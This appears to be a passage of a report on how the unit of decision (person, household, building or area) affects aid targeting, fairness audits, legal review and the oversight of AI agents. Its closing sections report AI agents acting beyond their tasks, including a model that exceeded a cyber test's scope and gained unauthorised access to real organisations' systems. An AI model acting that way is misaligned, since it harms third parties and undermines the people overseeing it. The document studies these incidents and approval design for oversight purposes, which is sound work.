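The study's main purpose was to find out whether protecting privacy changes the choice of unit. It used *differential privacy*, a guarantee that changing one person's data would barely change the probabilities of a system's outputs. When choosing areas, the agency adds random noise to each one's high-welfare share. One person can change the share in an area of N people by at most 1/N, so the noise can be small. At one possible privacy setting, its standard deviation is 1 percentage point for a block of 100 people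 and 0.01 percentage points for a district of 10,000.

For individuals, the agency adds noise when it calculates the welfare cut-off, then tells each person only whether they qualify. A person's own result has to depend on their own data, so the privacy guarantee limits what other people's results reveal about them. The upper bound on the total loss from the noise less than doubles when the population grows from 10,000 to a million, so the loss per person becomes tiny. In large populations, this kind of privacy causes little loss per person under either method and gives no strong reason to prefer one.

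Even with differential privacy, receiving an anti-poverty grant can reveal that someone is poor, which can lead to shame or to jealousy from neighbours. If everyone in an area gets the grant, receiving it reveals only where a person lives.

### Cash transfers in Togo

Togo's government targeted both areas and individuals in Novissi, an emergency cash programme during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) describes how, after a pilot around the capital, the government set out to extend the programme to 100 of the poorest of the country's 397 cantons (small administrative areas). People had to register with a SIM card, and a model used their phone records to predict how much they consumed each day.

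*Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review, compares this with choosing people by area alone. In the rural programme, the phone-based model had an AUC of 0.70, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Ranking people by canton gave 0.59, and ranking them by prefecture, a larger area, gave 0.64. The phone model also reduced *exclusion errors*, where eligible people get nothing, by 4–21% compared with the geographic methods. If a geographic method missed 500 of every 1,000 eligible people, the phone model would miss 395 to 480.

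These gains are useful, but many eligible people still miss out. The cantons' poor result also shows that targeting smaller areas doesn't always work better. This may be because the government had already limited the programme to the poorest cantons, so there was less inequality between them on which to base a ranking.

Phone data make individual predictions cheap, but they leave out people without phones, who may be among the poorest. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022) found that, among Afghan households with a phone, phone records identified the extremely poor almost as accurately as the usual measures of assets and consumption. The Togo model's accuracy differed between regions, so an average for the whole programme can hide places where the model misses more people.

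Without phone data, agencies often use a short household survey to estimate poverty. *Empirically Understanding the Value of Prediction in Allocation* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) gives a median survey cost of $13 per household, adjusted for local prices, and simulates annual transfers of $100 in Ethiopia. A programme with a budget of $25 for every household would spend 52% of it on surveying them all. In the worked case, with a budget of the same relative size, predictions had to cost less than 27.5% of the budget to beat the area method. The area method would therefore do better here, unless the agency reused the survey. Spread over four years of payments, the survey's cost would fall to 13% of the total budget.

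Surveying only some households is cheaper, but households without survey data usually cannot get aid. The same study cites a review of low- and middle-income countries that found the median national register covered 21% of households. If poor households were no more likely than others to be on such a register, aid based on it would miss most of them, even if every prediction for a registered household were correct.

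The test in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) measures whether a map correctly identifies the poorest areas, as ranked by reference data. It does not measure whether aid reaches eligible households, so even if a map passes the test, much of the aid could still go to households that are not poor.

### When a mistake is a missed benefit

When an agency gives help to a larger unit, the extra people usually gain something, whereas police or military action against a larger unit can harm more people who were not the target. A false positive normally means a grant goes to someone who needed it less, and a false negative means a person in need gets nothing. If the budget is fixed, each misdirected grant could have gone to an eligible person.

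If false positives do no harm, an agency can often achieve more by helping more people than by predicting need more accurately. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) used a mathematical model and data on German jobseekers to study what share of the worst-off an agency could find. Checking more people usually increased this share more than a similar improvement in prediction did. The exceptions were systems whose predictions explained almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. An agency still has to compare the costs, since hiring more caseworkers may cost more than improving a model.

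Some kinds of help can harm the people who receive them. Job training, for example, takes time away from looking for work, so it can delay a new job for someone who would have found one quickly. When Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues included this harm in their 2026 study, they found that adding training places could make people worse off overall and that better prediction became more valuable.

The same change would weaken the area method in the example town. Suppose each grant to a low-welfare resident does one unit of good and each grant to a high-welfare resident does h units of harm. The average gain per grant in the 25 chosen blocks is

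0.725 − 0.275h.

With no harm, the area programme's gain is 0.725. If the harm is as large as the benefit, the gain falls to 0.45, and perfect individual predictions are worth buying for up to 55% of the budget. If the harm is more than about 2.6 times the benefit, the area programme does more harm than good.

Missing out on a benefit can also be serious, as it was for the families in Telangana who lost subsidised food. Taking away help that people already rely on can harm them directly, so an agency needs stronger evidence to cancel a benefit than to decide who gets a new one first.

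The two methods also leave out different people. In the example town, the area method misses nearly 3,200 of the 5,000 low-welfare residents because they live on the other 75 blocks. Perfect individual predictions at 20% of the budget would miss a similar number, 3,000. But under the area method, a very poor person on a better-off block can never qualify, and the same people will miss out every year if the ranking of blocks stays the same. The agency could reduce this problem by reserving some grants for people on other blocks who apply. It would then need to assess only the applicants.

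## What a reviewer can check at each level

When an agency gives grants to whole blocks, a poor resident of a better-off block has no decision of their own to appeal against, because the agency never assessed them. An agency that scores people makes many more separate claims, but someone can check each one. *Reviewability* is how far a person with limited time can check an output, and how far an affected person can contest it. It has four parts:

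- whether facts could show a single output to be wrong
- how many outputs each reviewer faces
- whether the reviewer can see who else the action would affect
- whether the people it affects can learn of the output and contest it

| Unit | Could facts refute one output? | Outputs to review in the example town | Does the reviewer see who else is affected? | Can someone contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
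| Person | Yes for a recorded fact, not for a risk | 189 | Seldom | Yes, if they know about it |
| Household | Yes, if the reviewer knows which member's record to check | About 185 | Often, but perhaps with one score for all of them | Yes, but the evidence may concern another member |
| Building | Yes for its use, less easily for who is inside | 185 or fewer | Seldom | Only if the occupants know about it |
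| Area | Only over many cases, if the output is a risk | 10 blocks | Only as a population total | Rarely, since it names nobody |

### What could prove an output wrong

Telangana's system recorded that Bismillah Bee's family owned a car, and one registration number was enough to refute it. A risk score is harder to refute. If a model gives someone a 30% chance of being shot within 18 months, neither outcome proves the model wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes *diagnostic* tasks, whose answer a person could in principle find now, from *prognostic* tasks, which concern the future and which every predictor will sometimes get wrong.

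Outputs about households and buildings can also describe current conditions, which a reviewer may be able to check. Recent satellite images could have shown that the site in Minab was no longer a military base. The number of people inside a building is harder to check because it changes through the day, so a count that is correct at noon may be wrong by evening.

An output about an area is usually a rate or a risk, so a reviewer usually needs many records to check it. Suppose software gives a map cell a 2% chance of a burglary on each shift, and a reviewer thinks a 1% chance is equally likely to be right. A shift without a burglary lowers the probability that the software is right from 50% to only 49.7%. A burglary raises it to 67%, but burglaries are rare at either rate. To have about an 80% chance of confirming a true rate of 2%, and at most a 5% chance of wrongly confirming it if the true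 rate is 1%, the reviewer would need records from about 900 shifts, or ten months at three shifts a day.

Pooling 100 cells with the same forecast would cut this to nine shifts, but the test would then show only whether the forecast was right on average across those cells.

A reviewer who cannot test a personal risk score against the outcome can still check the records behind it. A record may belong to someone else, or the person may have died, as some people on Chicago's list had. Checking one resident's record shows much less about whether an area's figure is right. In a district of 10,000 people with 100 recorded cases, removing one false case changes the rate from 1% to 0.99%.

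### How much attention each person gets

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that court staff typically spend about four minutes on each default judgment, a ruling against someone who did not respond to a lawsuit. At that pace, a supervisor in the example town would need 12.6 hours to check the 189 flagged people. At the 20 seconds per target reported from Gaza, the same check would take about an hour. Checking ten blocks at four minutes each would take 40 minutes, but that is only 2.4 seconds per resident, so larger units shorten the reviewer's list without giving each person more scrutiny.

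*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three roles for a human overseer. Someone *in the loop* approves each decision, someone *on the loop* monitors the system and steps in for exceptions, and someone *over the loop* sets its objectives and reviews its overall performance. Approving each decision gives the strongest control, but it is slow, and overseers tend to rubber-stamp decisions when there are too many cases.

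Reviewers can save time by choosing which cases to check. In a test on hiring decisions, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranked individual decisions by a measure of bias. The top 5% contained 55% of the candidates the system had harmed, while a 5% sample chosen by group membership or at random contained only 6%. To find half the harmed candidates, a reviewer would have to check 1% of decisions using the individual ranking and 32% using the group method. This is a strong reason to keep individual outputs even when an auditor is looking for discrimination against a group. However, the comparison doesn't measure how many of the harmed candidates a reviewer would recognise after receiving their cases.

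### What the reviewer and the affected person can see

A list of names may not show how acting on it would affect other people. In the example town, searching the homes of the 189 flagged people would affect 567 others who would not appear on the supervisor's list. Adding the number of other residents beside each name would help. A household list would identify those residents, but if it gave only each household's highest score, the supervisor could not tell whose record had produced it.

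A record of a building may omit its occupants, as the record of the Minab site omitted the schoolchildren. An area's population total shows how many people an action could affect, but not where they are or how badly it might harm them.

People can contest an output only if they know about it. Chicago's police sent letters to some of the people on their list, which at least told them the police were watching. Families in Telangana who lost their claims to food cards got no such notice. Someone in a forecast cell may notice more patrols without learning that software chose the location. Even a resident who knew about the forecast would need data on the whole cell to dispute it.

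### Screeners with faulty scores

A software fault in Allegheny County's child protection tool provided rare evidence of what reviewers do with wrong scores. In the first version, some database queries returned zeros instead of the correct information about a family. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen. They analysed 11,802 calls that screeners had been free to dismiss.

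Screeners saw only the household's highest score. If any child scored 18 or more for the risk of removal, the screeners also saw a "mandatory" label and needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the call.

| What the screener saw | What the correct calculation gave | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory label | Label correct or incorrect | 66% |
| Mandatory label | No mandatory label | 57% |
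| Score of 11–15 | A higher score | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 | The same or a lower score | About 30% |

The researchers looked for two kinds of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. A reviewer makes an *omission error* by missing a problem that the system did not flag, and a *commission error* by acting on an incorrect flag. Screeners avoided many omission errors. When the correct calculation would have produced a mandatory label, they investigated at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the fault had lowered the removal score by more than 12 points.

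Later decisions suggest the screeners were often right. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11–15, the county opened a case in more than half of those whose score was too low and in 15% of the others.

They were less successful with scores that were too high. Below the highest scores, they showed no clear sign of treating inflated scores differently from correct ones. They also investigated 57% of calls with a false mandatory label, compared with about 45% of all calls. This comparison is rough because the falsely labelled calls may still have been riskier than average.

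The screeners did not follow the tool blindly, but they may not have recognised any particular score as wrong. They could reach a sound decision without noticing the error because they had heard the call and could look up the family's correct history in the county's data system. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so newer staff might rely on it more. The study was retrospective, so it cannot establish which of these advantages mattered most. It also cannot show whether screeners knew which child the family's score came from.

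Evidence from other settings is mixed. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grading error if they believed an AI system had made it. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, estimates that human oversight of an algorithm led to smaller racial, gender and socioeconomic gaps in investigations than the algorithm alone would have produced.

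*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment in selective college admissions. Reviewers saw scores from one of two models, and which model the scores came from did not systematically change their decisions. The researchers caution that this does not prove the reviewers were overseeing the model. Reviewers who ignored the scores would have produced the same result.

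### One at a time or in a batch

None of these experiments compared checking outputs one by one with approving them as a group. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so with human reviewers, so it is unknown how many errors a supervisor would miss by approving a list of 189 names instead of making 189 decisions.

The closest test used language models as the reviewers. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (2026) compared models' decisions about which studies to include in a research review when they screened the studies one at a time and in batches. For one model, Llama, batching changed between 5.6% and 26.7% of decisions, depending on the review. In one review, Llama's overall score rose from 0.37 to 0.46 on a scale that penalises missing a relevant study more than including an irrelevant one. An organisation that looked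 only at that score would have missed that 85 decisions got worse and only 29 improved. These figures are a reason to run the experiment with people, but they don't estimate its result, because people may respond to batches differently.

Batches can also delay the correction of errors when auditors check each selected case separately. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026), auditors check every decision whose confidence score is below a threshold, and a random share γ of the rest. Each error they find moves the threshold by

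η(1 − π − α)/π,

where π is the probability that they would check that decision (either 1 or γ), α is the target share of errors to miss, and η sets the size of the steps. If γ is 10% and α is 20%, an error found in a random check raises the threshold by 7η, so the auditors check more decisions from then on. An error in a low-confidence decision, which they were certain to check, lowers it by 0.2η.

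Several auditors can check decisions at once if they work in batches, but the threshold then changes only between batches. The guarantee on missed errors therefore improves with the number of batches, not the number of decisions. With 1,000 decisions in batches of 50, the auditors could adjust the threshold 20 times instead of 1,000.

A reviewer can detect some faults only by looking at a group of decisions. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a hiring system that selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. A reviewer who read only one rejected application could not see the difference in selection rates. But in groups this small, the difference is weak evidence of bias. If an employer drew seven names by lot from the same 20 people, three or fewer would be women half the time. The same rates among 1,000 women and 1,000 men would be very unlikely by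 chance.

An organisation can assign these checks to different people. In the hiring example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), one overseer looks for problems with individual applicants, such as poor audio in a video interview or an accent that the software may misunderstand. Another monitors ratings across groups of applicants, and each reports problems to the other. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), says real-time oversight may be the most consequential kind, because a person can still intervene before an output takes effect. However, a pattern across a group may become clear only after many outputs have affected people.

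### How borders change an audit

An auditor who compares outcomes between places has to decide where to draw the boundaries between them. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with 52 people on a map. A classifier gives 28 of them (54%) a negative outcome and the rest a positive one, but in one small cluster, 90% of outcomes are negative.

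An auditor looking at the same classifier decisions may or may not notice the cluster, depending on how the map is divided. If the auditor splits the map into two halves, the half containing the cluster has a negative rate of about 57%, so nothing looks wrong. Dividing the map into four strips in one direction isolates the cluster well enough to reveal it. With four strips in the other direction, each strip mixes people from the cluster with others, so the auditor misses it again.

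Saxena, Horn and colleagues (2024) warn in *Position* that a system can look fair by census tract and unfair by zip code. In *B-Fair*, Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research showing that developers could steer a model towards a wide range of fairness results on different partitions without reducing its accuracy. So if the auditor announces one partition in advance, a developer could tune the model to pass on that partition alone.

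### Scanning many regions

Saxena and colleagues, like Wong, recommend testing several plausible sets of borders. A *spatial scan statistic* does this more systematically. For each candidate region, it compares how well the data fit two explanations: that everyone has the same chance of a negative outcome, and that people inside the region have a different chance from those outside it.

Suppose the cluster in the 52-person example contains ten people, nine of them with negative outcomes. The data are then about 41 times as likely with separate rates inside and outside the cluster as with a single rate. For a half of the map that contains 28 people, 16 of them with negative outcomes, separate rates make the data only about 1.1 times as likely.

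A scan of many regions will find some high ratios by chance. To allow for this, the auditor shuffles the outcomes among the 52 people, scans the map again, records the highest ratio and repeats the process many times. If 30 of 999 shuffles produce a ratio at least as high as the highest one in the original scan, the *p*-value is 31/1,000, or about 3%.

Scanning still depends on the candidate regions and may miss an unusual cluster that falls between them. It can also identify the wrong people. In an example from Lettich and colleagues, a system treats 600 people unfairly, and the scan returns 1,000 people, including only 300 of the 600. The scan has found half the affected group, but 70% of the people it returned are not in that group.

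Most spatial audits place each person at a single address, so they can miss unfairness connected to the other places people visit. Lettich and colleagues describe a hypothetical lender that approves 40% of people who regularly visit a certain place of worship, discount supermarket and residential block, compared with 60% of everyone else. Their method groups people by these combinations of places. It detected unfairness well in thousands of artificial datasets, but using it on real people would require detailed records of their movements.

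Reviewers can also use the scan when nobody knows which decisions were correct. Because it doesn't use that information, it finds unequal outcomes without establishing whether there is a good reason for them.

### Measuring without borders

B-Fair avoids borders by comparing pairs of people. It first adjusts features relevant to the decision, such as income, for the effects of location. It then links people who are similar on the adjusted features and calculates

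T = Σ w|π_i − π_j|Δ / Σ w.

Here w is larger for more similar pairs, and π_i is the estimated probability that a resident at person i's location belongs to the protected group, such as an ethnic minority. Δ is 1 if only one of the pair got a bad outcome and that person lives where π is higher, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose there are two pairs of loan applicants, and both pairs are equally similar. In the first, a lender refuses someone living where 80% of residents belong to the minority and approves someone living where 20% do, so the pair contributes 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In the second, the lender approves both people, so the pair contributes 0. T is the average of the two contributions, 0.3.

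The measure needs precise locations and a decision about who is comparable, but it does not need administrative zones. It also leaves out some unfairness by design. If two similar people live in places with the same minority share and only one gets a loan, the pair adds nothing to the measure.

A fair system does not score zero either. If a lender refused each person in the first pair independently with a probability of 50%, there would be a 25% chance that only the person in the area with the higher minority share was refused. The pair's expected contribution would be 0.15. If the minority shares differed by only 10 percentage points, it would be 0.025. A segregated city can therefore get a higher score than an integrated one even if the lenders in both cities are fair.

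### Declaring the scale in advance

This dependence on geography is the reason for the title of *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026), by Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues. The paper proposes a six-step audit protocol:

1. The regulator declares who is comparable, with advice from experts and affected people.
2. The regulator declares how much geographical variation a fair system may show.
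3. The auditor models the effects of location without using the outcomes.
4. The auditor calculates the disparity and its uncertainty.
5. The auditor compares the result with what a fair system would produce in the same population.
6. The auditor reports the verdict together with the choices behind it.

In the second step, the regulator in effect chooses a unit by specifying the grid of points on which the model maps legitimate variation. In a city 10 kilometres wide, a five-by-five grid would put neighbouring points 2.5 kilometres apart. If the grid is too coarse, the audit may classify legitimate local differences as discrimination, and if it is too fine, the audit may classify real discrimination as legitimate. The regulator cannot tell from the data which differences are legitimate, so the protocol requires the regulator to choose the grid before seeing the outcomes.

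In tests of the protocol on simulated cities of 800 residents, an audit that did not allow for legitimate clustering flagged 15.9% of fair systems as unfair, and one that used a threshold from another population flagged up to 21%. Calibrating each audit on its own population reduced the false-alarm rate to between 3.4% and 6.2%, but also lowered the share of unfair systems detected from 27.4% to 22.4%.

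Passing the audit is therefore weak evidence that a system is fair. Suppose half of all audited systems are unfair, and the audit flags 22.4% of the unfair ones and 3.4% of the fair ones. About 87% of flagged systems would be unfair, but so would about 45% of those that passed. A flag doesn't prove what caused the disparity.

Saxena and colleagues raise a different objection to replacing hard borders with gradual ones in decisions themselves. A hard border may be arbitrary, but people can check which side of it they are on. A family can find out which school district an address is in and may make sacrifices to move there. If admission depended on a gradual border, the family could not tell how much a particular address would help. Wealthier families could avoid this uncertainty by living well inside a good district or paying for private school.

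### Rights to review and explanation

The main European rights to challenge automated decisions apply only to decisions about a particular person. Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, but organisations relying on it must let people obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

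This right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. If a caseworker genuinely considers each case before deciding, Article 22 generally does not apply, even if a score influenced the decision. If the caseworker approves a list without examining the names on it, the argument that Article 22 does not apply would be much weaker. The GDPR also does not cover police work on crime, which has its own directive.

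The AI Act adds two protections for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by recognising automation bias and overriding outputs. Article 86 gives people the right to have the organisation using a system explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This right covers decisions based on the output of most systems in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, if the decision significantly affects the person and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

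The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2026, changed some of these dates. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that it postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems, including human oversight, to 2 December 2027. Other high-risk duties will follow in August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are largely cosmetic and only give the EU more time. Postponing the high-risk duties does not by itself delay the right to an explanation, because Article 86 is in a different chapter.

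These rights fit personal outputs best. Explaining a household decision to one member may reveal another's private records. For instance, telling a parent why a family scored 18 could disclose a teenager's mental health history.

Whether an area score leads to a decision about an individual depends on how it is used. If an agency automatically rejects someone's grant application because of their postcode, it has made a decision about that person, and Article 22 may apply. If police send extra patrols to a map cell, this can lead officers to stop a resident more often, even though there may be no individual decision for that resident to contest or ask about.

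Article 14 may not fill this gap, because the police systems listed in Annex III mainly assess or profile individuals. A forecast of burglaries in a map cell may therefore not count as high-risk. Anti-discrimination law could help if patrols or services disadvantage a protected group. But Saxena and colleagues point out that US law does not prohibit basing a decision on location alone, so an audit that compares places without considering race or another protected characteristic may do little to help a claimant.

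Required audits can reveal harms that no individual could prove alone. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless the tools have had an independent bias audit within the past year and a summary of the results is public. A similar rule for area forecasts could show residents how a system treats their neighbourhood, although the findings would depend on the borders or scale the auditor used.

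## How large an action an AI agent may take

A company that sets up an AI agent can usually choose how much the agent does in one action, whereas a police force cannot change how many people live at an address. The company can let the agent delete a single file, a whole folder, or everything with one command. This choice determines how often someone has to approve an action and how much damage one mistake can do.

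### How developers define an action

An agent acts through *tools*, which are functions that developers connect to a language model for tasks such as searching the web, editing a file or sending an email. The model receives a description of each tool and writes a request in a fixed format. Other software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) breaks each request into seven parts. The table applies them to an invented example.

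| Part of the request | Example |
|---|---|
| Chain of authority | An employee, then the company's agent |
| Operation | Delete |
| Target | The folder "2019 invoices" |
| Arguments | Include subfolders: yes |
| Permission scope | The archive drive, for this task only |
| Session context | Tuesday's clean-up, while the employee is logged in |
| Evidence for an audit | The employee's instruction and the file list the agent read |

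The arguments an agent passes to a tool can matter as much as its choice of tool. If a folder holds five files and its subfolders hold 45, changing a delete tool's "include subfolders" argument from "yes" to "no" reduces the deletion from 50 files to five.

The *permission scope* sets which operations the agent may perform, on what, and for how long. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how software developers handle agents' permission requests, describes several such scopes. GitHub's coding agent can save changes to its own copy of a project but cannot put them directly into the main version. Two other coding agents, Copilot CLI and Codex, let a user approve an action once or grant broader permission for the session or longer.

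An agent can also propose a plan, such as finding all files older than five years, checking that nobody has opened them recently and then deleting them. If the user approves the plan as a whole, the plan becomes the review unit, although the agent still sends the software a separate request at each step. The user may be approving the deletion before the agent has identified the files.

An action's *reach* is everything it can change, which may be much more than the user has in mind. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison describes asking a coding agent to find out why a web page had an unwanted scrollbar. When he came back, the agent was opening windows in Firefox and then Safari, though he hadn't told it to control a browser. It could do this because the text commands it ran on the computer could also operate other programs. This did no harm, but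 someone who assumed that a coding agent could affect only code would have misjudged its reach.

An agent can also exceed its task while staying within its permissions. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that an agent given access to an entire workspace to change one project also changed other projects.

Surapani and colleagues argue that software should check each request when the agent makes it, instead of trusting the agent for a whole session because it holds a valid login. One of the main unsolved problems they identify is *aggregation bounds*, or limits on what permitted actions can add up to. If an agent is allowed to delete any one file, it can delete 1,000 files in 1,000 steps unless another rule caps the total.

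### A thousand old files

Suppose an agent has to delete 1,000 old files, stored in 20 folders of 50. Each action has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, however many files it deletes. When an action is wrong, every file it deletes is one that someone needed.

| Size of each action | Approval requests | Expected loss | Chance of any loss | Largest loss from one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One file | 1,000 | 10 files | Nearly 100% | 1 file |
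| One folder | 20 | 10 files | 18% | 50 files |
| All files | 1 | 10 files | 1% | 1,000 files |

If an agent takes k actions that each cover m files and have an error rate of p, the expected loss is k × m × p files. Since k × m is always 1,000, the expected loss doesn't depend on the size of the actions. The chance of any loss is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is also the formula for the chance of wrongly flagging a household under the any-member rule.

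The best choice depends on which losses the company can tolerate. A company that deletes file by file will usually lose between 4 and 16 files, which is acceptable if staff can easily recreate them. A single command has a 99% chance of losing nothing, so it would suit a company that breaks the law if it loses even one record. But a company that could not survive losing all 1,000 files should avoid it.

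The error rate may differ among the three sizes. An agent that makes one large deletion might check it more thoroughly and have an error rate of 0.2%, which would cut the expected loss to two files. If it found the larger task harder and had an error rate of 3%, the expected loss would be 30 files.

The cause of the errors matters too. The table applies to an agent that sometimes picks the wrong target, such as the wrong folder. Suppose instead that people still need 1% of the files, scattered at random, and the agent cannot recognise them. It then deletes about 10 needed files whatever the size of its actions. About 40% of the folders contain at least one needed file, so many more folder deletions are partly wrong, but each of those removes only one or two needed files on average instead of 50.

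Errors may also share a cause. If there is a 1% chance that the agent has misread the instruction and will delete new files instead of old ones, working file by file has the same 1% chance of destroying all 1,000 files as deleting them all at once. Small actions reduce the loss from such a mistake only if someone notices it and stops the agent partway.

### Approval fatigue

Asking a person for approval 1,000 times gives them many chances to catch an error, but they may stop reading the requests. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click every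 ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

These figures are self-reported, and the researchers think the share who had become less careful is probably an underestimate. They recruited respondents through contacts and social media, so the percentages may not apply to all developers.

Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of its permission requests in actual use. A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. In the file example, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests are harmful and a user refuses 70. The user might have refused all 50 harmful requests and 20 harmless ones, or 70 harmless requests and no harmful ones. To find out which, researchers would need to know how many harmful requests the user approved.

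Developers also pay more attention to some requests than to others. In the survey, 77% said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 98% said they were more willing to let an agent read than do other things. Sixty-nine percent were less willing to allow deletion, and 23% said they would never allow it. One interviewee had seen an agent ask to delete the C drive, the main drive on a Windows computer. A user who approved everything by default would have allowed this request, despite how much it would have deleted.

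Reviewer fatigue can change which option is best in the file example. If a reviewer catches 20% of the wrong actions when there are 1,000 requests, the expected loss falls to eight files. It falls to two files if the reviewer catches 80% when there are 20 requests, and to one file if the reviewer catches 90% when there is only one. At ten seconds each, the 1,000 requests would also take almost three hours. These detection rates are invented, and the result depends on what the reviewer sees. If the single request shows only "delete 1,000 files" and the reviewer catches 10% of errors, the expected loss is nine files, one more than when the files are reviewed one at a time.

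### Steps, plans and standing rules

Developers can avoid constant requests by setting rules in advance. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. It compared approving each action, having a model review each action, and writing rules beforehand about which consequences were acceptable. The written rules blocked less overreach than either other method, and people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions while the agent was working. For most rules, participants chose "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent made a request.

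A person can also check an agent's work at intervals. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, which Salerno and colleagues also cite, 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at points during a task instead of only at the end. This is evidence of what people prefer, not of how many errors they catch, but the preference makes sense because an early error can spoil everything the agent does afterwards and force it to start again.

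Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with a 2% chance of error, and a reviewer always notices an error at the next check. The agent then has to redo every step since the last check it passed.

| When the reviewer checks | Average steps performed | Average checks |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 30 | 1.5 |
| Every five steps | 22 | 4.4 |
| After every step | 20.4 | 20.4 |

Of these options, checking every five steps takes the least total work, including the checks, if one check takes as much work as about 0.1 to 2.7 steps. Checking after every step saves the agent little extra work and needs almost five times as many checks. The calculation assumes that the agent can repeat its steps. If step 7 sends an email to all the company's customers, a check after step 10 comes too late, so the reviewer needs to check before step 7.

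Neither Yan's experiment nor Zhou's compared approving a whole plan at the start with approving the same steps individually. Developers mix several methods of supervising agents. Among the survey respondents, 69% interrupted or redirected agents while they worked, 52% checked the result at the end, 51% set limits in advance and 31% reviewed changes step by step.

Salerno and colleagues suggest making the level of approval depend on what could go wrong and whether someone can undo it. Each request would show whether and how the user can reverse the action, and irreversible actions would get a stronger warning or need a second confirmation. Suppose reliable backups cover 900 of the 1,000 files, and the other 100 are in two folders of 50. The agent could delete the 900 without asking and request approval for each folder separately. The user would get only two requests, and no single error could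 permanently destroy more than 50 files.

Such tiers work only if the system classifies actions correctly. A backup may be out of date, and restoring a file does not help if the agent has already sent it to the wrong person. Tiers also need to account for the user's intent. Even a reversible action can be unwelcome if it is unrelated to the task, and 67% of respondents said they were less likely to approve requests for such actions.

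### Failure rates by step, task and transcript

The unit also affects how safe an agent appears in an evaluation. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The failure rate per run was therefore 21%.

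If each run had 200 actions, each with the same independent chance of failure, and a working session had ten runs, the same result would give very different failure rates per action, per run and per session.

| Unit | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| One action | 0.12% |
| One run of 200 actions | 21% |
| One session of ten runs | 90% |

All three figures could accurately describe the same agent. A company might prefer to publish 0.12%, but someone planning to use the agent for ten similar tasks would care more about 90%. With only 43 runs, the true rate per run could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The test was also unusual because it was a hacking challenge, the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. The rate is therefore not a reliable estimate for ordinary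 office work.

A rate per action also depends on how an agent divides its work into actions. Suppose two agents each fail once in ten tasks, but one takes 100 actions per task and the other takes 200. The second agent's failure rate per action is half as high, though it is no safer.

The measured rate of incidents can depend greatly on which cases are counted. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, or records of a model's work, from cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have had internet access. It found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, or about one per 47,000 transcripts. Anthropic then found a fourth case in a set that the first scan had missed, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The wider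 search found the same four cases and no others as severe, or about one per 120 million transcripts.

The rate fell by a factor of more than 2,500 even though the number of known incidents rose. The wider search included many transcripts in which this kind of incident was much less likely or impossible. It also counted logs from *subagents*, to which an agent delegates parts of a task, so a single task could produce several transcripts. The larger search is good evidence that there were few similar incidents, but the lower rate is weak evidence about the risk when a model in a hacking test can reach the internet.

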